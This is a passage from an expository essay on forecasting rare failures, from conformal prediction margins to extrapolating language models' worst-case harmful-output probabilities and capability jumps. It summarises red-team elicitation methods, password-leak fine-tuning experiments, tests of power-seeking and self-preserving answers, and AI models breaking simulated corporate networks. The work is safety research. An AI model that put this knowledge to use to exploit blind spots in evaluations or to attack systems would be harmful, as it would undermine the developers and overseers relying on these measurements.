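Suppose 10 of her 250 calibration days were hot, but half of all days next summer will be. Hot days will be 12.5 times as common, so each hot calibration day gets a weight of 12.5, and each of the others gets about 0.52. When she sets the margin for a hot day next summer, that day also gets a weight of 12.5, which is 4.8% of the total. Her margin is therefore finite at $\alpha=5\%$ but infinite at $\alpha=4\%$. If only one calibration day had been hot, the new day would have a third of the total weight, and the margin would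 be infinite at any useful $\alpha$.

The method also requires the relation between conditions and outcomes to stay the same. If her customers have bought air conditioners since the calibration period, a hot day now brings a higher load than it used to. Her margin could then be too small even if her weights are exactly right.

No reweighting of the earlier flights could make them represent Challenger's launch at 31 °F, because none of them had launched anywhere near that temperature. The engineers' advice not to launch below 53 °F amounted to an infinite margin.

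### Concrete, engines and a winter

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested twelve forecasting methods on seven engineering datasets, aiming for 95% coverage. They tested each method under the conditions it had trained on, then under a mild shift and a severe one. In the mild shift, the new conditions were more extreme on average but still overlapped the old ones. The severe shift meant, for example, predicting the strength of concrete samples more than 28 days old from younger ones, or a power station's output on days hotter than any in the training data.

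The four conformal methods had this average coverage:

| Method | Same conditions | Mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal, with quantile forecasts | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Conformal, with a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, where finite |

Under the mild shift, average coverage looked tolerable, but some subgroups had much worse coverage. For three of the datasets, the subgroups were bands of the variable that had shifted, so an engineer could see coverage get worse further from the old data. An operator could likewise have good coverage over a whole year but poor coverage on the hottest days, which are the days the margin was meant for.

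Under the severe shift, coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for all eleven methods that always gave a finite interval. Some of them used decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the last value they trained on. When Lawal and colleagues tested buildings with more glass than any in the training data, two tree-based methods kept predicting a heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, while the actual average was 25.4. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it added a margin suited to the earlier buildings to a forecast that was now too low.

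The Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, did better by giving very wide intervals. Under the severe shift, these intervals averaged two-thirds of the full range of outcomes. On one dataset, a version of the model without conformal calibration reached full coverage, but its intervals were twice as wide as that range, too wide to be useful to an engineer.

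Weighted conformal prediction gave an infinite interval for 85% of cases under the severe shift, and for 98% on the five datasets where the new conditions lay wholly outside the old ones. Lawal and colleagues reasonably regard this as the right response. But even the finite intervals were not always safe. On the concrete dataset, the method gave a finite interval in only 3% of cases, and a third of those were misses. The method failed because no calibration data came from the region where the engineers needed a margin, a problem that is not specific to these datasets. The study is a preprint covering seven datasets, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other problems.

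Extreme value theory can give a finite answer in some of these cases if the tails of the distribution behave as the theory assumes. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) use it to extend forecasts to inputs beyond the training range. They convert the input and the outcome to a common scale, on which many relationships become nearly straight lines at the edge of the data, and then extend the line. Under the tail assumption, the relative error is guaranteed to shrink as the sample grows.

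The method predicts the median outcome, so a planner would still have to add a margin. It also assumes that the pattern at the edge of the data continues beyond it. That may be reasonable for river flow in rain slightly heavier than any in the data, but it would be risky for a rubber seal at freezing point, with only 23 flights to show where the edge is.

### Learning from misses

One of the seven datasets came from a street-level air-quality sensor in Italy. Lawal and colleagues calibrated their methods on data from before December and tested them on the winter that followed. The sensor readings looked much the same, but a given reading now corresponded to a different level of carbon monoxide. Coverage for a Gaussian process fell to about 70% in December and stayed there through March. A reference instrument beside the sensor recorded the true level every hour, so an engineer could have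 seen the misses as they happened and widened the margin.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a rule. The operator still takes her margin from ranked past errors, but she changes the miss rate she asks for each day:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is her long-run target, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the load exceeded the limit that day (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next margin. A day without a miss raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the margin slightly. The changes balance when she has 19 days without a miss for each miss, which is a miss rate of 5%.

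The rule comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the data do, even if an opponent chooses them. Once $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the margin is infinite and a miss is impossible, so $\alpha_t$ can never fall below $-\gamma$. For a similar reason it can never rise above $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the daily changes then shows that after $T$ days

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

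If she starts at $\alpha_1=0.05$, the right-hand side after 1,000 days is 0.96/10, or 0.096. So the rule guarantees only that her average miss rate is within 9.6 percentage points of the target, and it could be as high as 14.6%. Narrowing the guarantee to one percentage point takes 9,600 days, or about 26 years.

In practice the rule can do much better than the formula guarantees. Gibbs and Candès tested it on forecasts of stock volatility with a target of 90% coverage. With their settings, the formula guarantees two-year coverage only to within 36 percentage points. But for the four stocks they show in detail, coverage over any two years stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. They picked those four from twelve because the method with a fixed miss rate had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive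 rule did well on all twelve.

The operator also has to choose the step size. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that performance is highly sensitive to this choice and that a small step makes the margin adapt slowly. A large step makes the margin swing between too narrow and too wide. Several later methods adjust the step automatically, but they can still correct the margin only after errors are observed.

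Very small targets cause a worse problem. Suppose she wants a miss rate of 0.1%, keeps $\gamma=0.01$, and has a miss on the first day. Then $\alpha_t$ drops from 0.001 to about −0.009, and each later day raises it by only 0.00001. Her margin would then be infinite for the next 899 days. Her long-run miss rate would match the target, but only because she had spent almost two and a half years with a limit that no equipment could meet.

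Calm periods are also dangerous. With the 5% target, 200 days without a miss raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.15, so her margin covers only the smallest 85% of past errors. Like procyclical margins in markets, it is thinnest just after a long quiet spell. The rule should behave this way if she wants 5% misses, because a margin that never fails is wider than that target requires. The rule suits a shop that can run out of milk one day in twenty and order more the next.

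The rule does not suit a danger where one miss is fatal, because it corrects the margin only after a miss. Its guarantee also counts all misses equally, whether they trip a switch or destroy the network. If NASA had used the rule and counted each lost shuttle as a miss, it would have had no misses in 24 flights and would have reduced the margin after every flight. The commission thought NASA had done something similar without a formula, accepting growing risks because it "got away with it last time".

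NASA could have counted any damage to an O-ring as a miss. With a 5% target and a step of 0.01, seven misses in 24 flights lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to −0.008. The margin is then infinite, so the shuttle would not launch. A different step size would have changed the date on which this happened, but the damage that gave warning was on record well before the disaster.

A rule that adjusts the margin by counting small breaches works only if smaller failures of the same sort come before the dangerous one. While the Swiss central bank defended its floor of 1.20 francs per euro, the euro hardly ever traded below it, so such a rule would have had almost no breaches to count.

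## Can a thousand test prompts forecast the worst of billions?

The developer of a language model can get more warning than the traders who relied on the Swiss floor. The model chooses each word of its answer partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on the first attempt and give a harmful answer on the thousandth. The developer can estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every test prompt. The model came closer to failing on a prompt with a probability of 5% than on one with 0.001%, even if it refused both.

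Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and then people send it billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in the test. The method estimates each test prompt's elicitation probability, $p$, which is the probability that the prompt produces a particular kind of bad output. It then extrapolates from the highest values of $p$ in the test to the highest value that a far larger number of prompts would contain, much as a hydrologist extrapolates from measured floods to a 1,000-year flood.

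### A line through the ten worst prompts

Raw probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because a rising line soon passes 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, $\psi$ goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, so every point on a line through the scores converts back to a possible probability, $p=\exp(-e^{-\psi})$.

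The method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share $S$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is a straight line, $\log S=a\psi+b$, with $a$ negative. The developer ranks the test prompts, takes the ten highest scores, and finds $a$ and $b$ by least squares. Setting $S=1/n$ and solving for the score gives the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

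(The published formula has $\log n-b$ instead, which is a slip in the sign.)

Suppose the line passes through −1.5 at one prompt in 100 and −1.0 at one in 1,000, so that $a$ is about −4.6 and $b$ about −11.5. It then rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer:

| Rarity of the prompt | Score ψ | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
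| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt would get a harmful answer on roughly 7% of attempts. Using the line, the developer would expect about 37% for the worst of 100,000.

A deployment can be unsafe even when the maximum $p$ is low, because small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a $p$ of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one bad output is over 99.99%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the line to forecast this combined risk and the share of prompts whose $p$ exceeds a chosen level.

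The straight line assumes that the scores have a tail index of zero, the number that describes the tail's shape in the limit theorems described earlier. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by comparing the search for the worst prompt to training a language model, since both are kinds of optimisation. When developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the tail index is zero, and the Ahr example showed how much can depend on that number.

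### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues simulated deployments so that they could check their forecasts against known results. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts meant to elicit information about it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast results for another 10,000 to 90,000, with two Claude models and the corresponding base models.

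Their forecast of the highest $p$ was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses the mean and spread of all the test scores instead of the ten highest, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. So fitting the tail separately, as extreme value theory recommends, does help.

Coming within a factor of ten is a stricter standard than it sounds, because the probabilities in these tests ranged over some forty orders of magnitude. The bad misses are more worrying. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so even if the 72% of forecasts that met the standard had all been wrong by the full factor of ten, the other 28% would still have to be wrong by 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

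Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the average forecast error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work for general readers, 86% of the forecasts that used about 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact sentence. A developer can compute that quickly from the model's word probabilities, but the model's answers can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest $p$ in the test would stay the highest would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

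The researchers also tested prompts that were not attacks. They gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how likely it was to pick the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

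The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. A deployment of a billion prompts would be a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend that far, since it takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale.

This seems optimistic. Suppose a safer model has a score of −4 at one prompt in 100 and −3.5 at one in 1,000, where $p$ is about four in a quadrillion. A line through these points reaches −0.5 at one in a billion, where $p$ is 0.19. But even the best fitting method can determine the slope from ten points only to within about a third. If the score at one in 1,000 is right but the true slope is a third lower, $p$ at one in a billion is 0.011. If the slope is a third higher, it is 0.55. The developer would learn only that the worst prompt in a billion succeeds between about 1% and 55%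 of the time, and even that assumes the tail stays straight.

### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the error of this forecast mathematically. They write the forecast score minus the actual highest score as

$$T+C-G,$$

plus a remainder that becomes negligible in large tests if the tail is close enough to exponential. $T$ is noise from the luck of the draw, $C$ comes from curvature in the tail, and $G$ appears when the test lacks a kind of prompt that people later send.

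The noise would be there even if the tail were perfectly straight. The fit places the highest of 1,000 scores at the level that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds. The share of prompts that actually exceeds it varies from test to test and, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. Treating a score as more common than it is makes the line rise too fast, so the forecast is too high on average. This may partly explain why fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

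Schwarzer and Niekum quantify the noise in one of their own experiments, where they forecast the worst of 891 prompts from the ten highest scores among 44. On a straight tail, the average forecast is too high, equaling the highest score expected from about 2.7 times as many prompts. Small changes to the fitting method remove this bias but can't remove the scatter. The typical remaining error is equivalent to misjudging the number of prompts by a factor of about 14.

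Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on a forecast that errs on the high side as a safety margin, because the size of the overestimate depends on the number of prompts and the shape of the tail. It is better to make the forecast accurate and then add a margin deliberately.

Curvature makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. For example, with a heavier tail, the score in the table might rise by 0.6 and then 0.7 over the next two factors of ten, instead of 0.5 each time. It would then reach 0.3 at one prompt in 100,000, and $p$ would be 0.48 instead of 0.37.

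If a kind of prompt is missing from the test, its absence can only make the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a rare kind with a $p$ of 0.9. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. In that case the developer still forecasts 0.37 for the worst of 100,000 prompts, although about ten of them will have a $p$ of 0.9. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. That prediction can fail in summer, when many lakes have a warm upper layer of nearly even temperature with a sharp drop beneath it, because readings from the warm layer don't show where the drop begins.

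Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on prompts that real people had written, using those marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

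In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast of the worst of 2,050 prompts based on 250 test prompts was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment was only about eight times larger than the test.

These results look very different from those of Jones and colleagues, who found that 34% of forecasts were low. The source of the prompts may explain much of the difference. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a given substance with the same model and instructions, so a small sample probably represented the rest fairly well. Real users write about many topics in many styles, which leaves more room for rare kinds of prompt. This explanation is uncertain because the models and the bad outputs also differed. But a company that releases a chat model will receive prompts more like those in WildChat.

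### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting method can't make up for a missing kind of prompt, so Schwarzer and Niekum keep the method and fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model a little further towards a narrower goal. Ordinary safety training isn't a substitute for this fine-tuning, because it may lower every score and still leave the worst prompts far above the line.

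At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test, compare its forecast with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. The split has to change each time. When they kept it fixed, training raised the scores of those particular test prompts, which improved the forecast only for that split.

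A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In the main experiment, the model has a secret password that it must never reveal, and the prompts are attempts to extract it. In one version with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The safeguard blocks any part of an adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

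With the safeguard and changing splits, fine-tuning divided the squared error on new passwords by about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, divided the squared error by less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. Fine-tuning for forecasts did no better there than ordinary training for reward until a correction was added to both. It then divided the squared error by 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

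The password result has limited practical use because fine-tuning also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the accuracy of a forecast hardly matters when the risk is that small. A gentler version of the fine-tuning is closer to what a developer would need. It lets scores that have fallen too far rise back towards their original values, and it discourages bunching of the high scores, which would shrink the error without straightening the tail. This version lowered the highest leak probability by only 2.6 orders of magnitude and reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4.

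On the real prompts from WildChat, the original version ruined the models' replies in its first runs. The gentler version let the models answer normally and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved on 33 of the 40 sets of prompts that Schwarzer and Niekum kept out of training. The gain is encouraging but modest, because cutting the squared error by that factor reduces the error itself by less than half.

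They fine-tuned no model larger than 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks, and their real prompts all came from one collection. Most of their risk scores also cover only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from both the original and fine-tuned versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the fine-tuned version in none.

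The method also still requires developers to know about the rare kind of prompt. In the experiments, the training data contained the kinds of prompt that the small tests tended to miss, and a developer who has such prompts can already test on them directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests. The method has no evident way to prepare a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

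### Making the failures common

Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities requires good estimates of them, and sampling answers one by one is slow when failures are rare. If $p$ is one in 10,000, 500 answers have a 95% chance of including no harmful one. Jones and colleagues suggested a more efficient method, importance sampling, and two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning developed it for language models.

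Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample $k$ answers $x_i$ from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

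where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original one time in 10,000. Then 500 samples contain about 250 harmful answers with an average weight of 0.0002, and the estimate comes out at about 0.0001. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

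They also show that testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

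Rewording a request can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every request. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated $p$ was below one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst paraphrase. A developer who tests only one wording of each request may therefore miss dangerous wordings of the same request.

Angell and colleagues could reliably predict, from 30% of these paraphrases, the chance that the worst of the other prompts would exceed a given $p$. This was an easy test, though, because the other 70% is only 2.3 times as many prompts. They also split the paraphrases at random, so there was about a 96% chance that every original request had at least one paraphrase in the 30%, and the prediction was hardly tested on kinds of request missing from the sample.

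In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues use a method from statistical physics that can reach much rarer outputs. They take a text from the model, cut it, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours unusual results. After many rounds, they reweight the texts to recover the original probabilities. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study texts that the model would produce about once in a hundred trillion tries. But the model was a tiny one that writes children's stories, and the rare property in their main example was being hard to read.

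Both papers estimate the probability of rare outputs for prompts that the researcher already has. Dorman and colleagues point out that this complements the work of Jones and colleagues, because accurate probabilities for a few prompts can be used to extrapolate to many. Researchers can also apply importance sampling to the prompts themselves, by testing risky prompts more often than users send them and then correcting for the difference. Wu and Hilton did this to estimate the probability that a model produces one particular rare word or word fragment. But researchers still need to know which prompts are risky or have a way to search for them.

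The sample can also miss a kind of harmful output. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 0.0001 and in another with probability 0.001, and the unsafe version makes the first failure common but the second even rarer. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version then probably contains only the first failure, and the estimate is 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.0011. Angell and colleagues can blend some of the original model into the unsafe version so that it can produce any answer the original can, but 500 samples may still miss the second failure. Their method also requires access to the model's internal workings and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, which sometimes misclassifies them.

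Another reason Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation is that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if they are severe. This is probably a small concern for a model that only writes text for researchers to read. It is more serious for an agent that can send messages or run programs, and a developer might reasonably accept the larger errors of extrapolation in that case.

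Jones and colleagues also propose repeating the forecast while people use the model. The developer would track the highest $p$ so far and refit the line as prompts arrive, so each forecast would have to extend only a little beyond the prompts already seen. This would help if the danger rises gradually, but it would give no warning of a new attack that succeeds nine times in ten from the first day.

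## Does past AI progress show how large the next jump can be?

A forecast built from test prompts applies only to the model tested. The developer's next model may be able to do things that the old one couldn't, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. A cautious developer therefore keeps a buffer between what its best model can do and the level at which a model could cause serious harm. The buffer has to cover at least the jump from one model to the next, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

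If progress were steady, the developer could predict the size of the next step from the trend. But a jump, meaning a gain well beyond what the trend predicted, would make that estimate too low. An obvious way to allow for jumps is to look at the size of past steps.

### Twice the largest recent step

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on more than 50 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it published scores for the models that have held the record since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 125.82. Suppose a developer had used these scores to set its buffer, always keeping twice the largest step in the record over the past year. These are some of the steps, each measured from the previous record:

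| Release | Model | Score | Step | Buffer just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.85 | 5.85 | 2.4 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.74 | 6.18 | 11.7 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 2.95 | 12.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 3.38 | 5.9 |

In September 2024 the buffer was less than half of what the developer needed. That month OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and its step was far larger than any before it. Four models had set records in the previous year. If the steps had been exchangeable, the next one would have had a one-in-five chance of exceeding all four, by the $1/(n+1)$ rule. A new largest step was therefore unsurprising, but the four earlier steps gave no reason to expect one nearly five times as large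 as the largest of them.

After o1, the rule made the buffer too large. It set 12.4 points, while the largest step of 2025 was 2.95. At the pace of recent years, 12.4 points is more than ten months of progress, so a developer following the rule would have stopped far earlier than that year's steps required. On 17 December 2025, o1's step became a year old and dropped out of the window. The buffer fell to 5.9 points, slightly too small to cover another step as large as o1's.

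Changing the multiplier doesn't help much. A factor of five would barely have covered o1-preview, but applying it to o1's step gives a buffer of 31 points, most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

Epoch AI counts only 17 new record-holders between GPT-4 and June 2026, which gives very few steps to learn from. The scores also change, because Epoch AI fits the index to all models at once, so new test results for one model can shift the scores of others. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.32 points, compared with 1.04 in the earlier table, and the 90% interval for GPT-4's score alone is more than nine points wide. The two big steps hardly change, at 5.8 and 6.0 points, but nobody could have applied the rule to exactly these numbers in 2024.

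The steps also depend on when companies release models. OpenAI announced o3 three days after releasing o1 but didn't release o3 until April 2025. If the announced version was as good as the released one, the best model known to exist improved by another 4.4 points in those three days. On the day it released o1-preview, OpenAI also released a smaller model, o1-mini, which scored 0.7 points higher. Counting the two releases as one step makes that step 6.6 points and raises the next buffer to 13.1.

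### One record, three growth rates

A developer might extrapolate a growth rate instead of relying on single steps. It then has to decide how much of the past to include, just as the electricity operator had to choose the length of her window.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for the best models' horizons over three periods. The last column below shows the horizon that each doubling time implies for the best model six months after one with a horizon of 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

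| Data since | Doubling time (days) | Growth in six months | Horizon after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 1.9 times | 10 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 2.6 times | 14 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 4.2 times | 22 hours |

All three rates are reasonable estimates from the same data. If the danger level were a 16-hour task, a developer using either of the two longer windows would expect to stay below it for six months, while one using the shortest would expect to cross it within that time.

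Growth has probably become faster, because METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196.5. That favours a short window, but a short window contains few models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that when METR first suggested a speed-up in 2024, it had only six models to go on. The same post argues that the fast pace is probably temporary. Companies have been spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing its share of their computing budgets at the same rate. A forecaster who accepts this argument should expect slower growth than the shortest window implies, but the argument relies on knowledge of budgets and training methods, and the time horizons alone can't show whether it is right.

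The choice of tasks affects the growth estimate nearly as much as the choice of window. METR had just replaced some of its tasks and added longer ones. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which implies growth of 3.2 times in six months, compared with 4.2 times on the new set. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

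METR is also unsure of the starting point. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 2.3 times the central estimate, an increase that would take about three and a half months at the fastest growth rate and nearly eight at the slowest. A buffer has to cover this error as well as future growth, because the model may already be closer to the danger level than the developer thinks.

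In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that within a month of making her forecasts for software engineering, she thought they were much too conservative. In early 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. From the same starting point, the 88.6-day doubling time would have given more than 100 hours.

### Two trends broken in six months

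The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with a more dangerous skill, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It tests models on this skill and calculates the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. To keep results comparable, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, using data since late 2024. This raised the expected growth over the next six months from 1.7 times to 2.4 times. AISI then tested two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above both trends.

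AISI checked the 4.7-month figure by leaving out one model at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on any single model. This is a sensible check on the estimate of past growth, but it doesn't test whether the next model will follow the trend. A developer who used 4.1 to 5.0 months as the range for future growth would have set a buffer that almost immediately proved too small.

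AISI says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are an isolated break from the old trends or the start of a faster one. It also can't tell how far above the old trends they are, because its tasks are too short to measure this. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The gauge at Altenahr had a similar limit, since it stopped recording before the flood reached its peak.

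Mythos Preview was a jump in cyber skills but stayed close to the trend in software engineering. AISI calculated from METR's software tasks that the doubling time was 4.2 months without the model and 4.0 months with it.

Capabilities also improved between versions of the same named model. AISI later received an updated version of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. A buffer rule based on steps between releases would miss gains like this.

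AISI responded by building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that building it took five months and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The successful models ran experiments on the defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

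AISI gave many caveats, including that the network had no human defenders, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. In a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations should revisit their risk assessments. But he warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

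According to The Jakarta Post, AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow down. That fairly describes the tests so far. But the best models nearly always solve the six long tasks and always solve the network, so these tests would not reveal a slowdown among more capable models.

### A smooth index can hide a jump

General ability has risen much more steadily. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without long reasoning and another to the reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. All 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 lie within about two points of their line.

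This steadiness is a poor guide to particular dangers. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke AISI's trends, scored 158.7 on the general index, slightly below the line for its release date. An index that combines more than 50 tests largely averages out a leap in one skill. If a developer sets its buffer in points of general ability because those are easiest to predict, the buffer also has to allow for dangerous skills that improve faster than the average.

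Even on the general index, the move from the first line to the second was hard to recognise at the time. The top of Epoch AI's 90% band for the next model on the first line was about 137.7 points in September 2024. Both o1-preview and o1-mini scored below that, so they could have been good models on an unchanged trend. Only o1, in December, was clearly above the band, by about three and a half points. Epoch AI drew the band afterwards, using models released up to February 2025, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had even less evidence.

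A single high score can be a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old pace, or the first point on a steeper line. It is now fairly clear that 2024 was the start of a steeper line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A developer setting a buffer in late 2024 had to do so before later models showed which case applied, and AISI was in the same position in 2026.

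### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Some other researchers doubt that the underlying abilities jump at all.

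Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring methods often created the apparent sudden jumps in ability, because many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When they scored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, the sudden rise became gradual.

AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and shows how this can happen. Suppose a model completes each step with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then completes the whole attack with probability $q^{32}$. If each new model halves the failure rate per step, the results look like this:

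| Success per step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97.5% | 44% |

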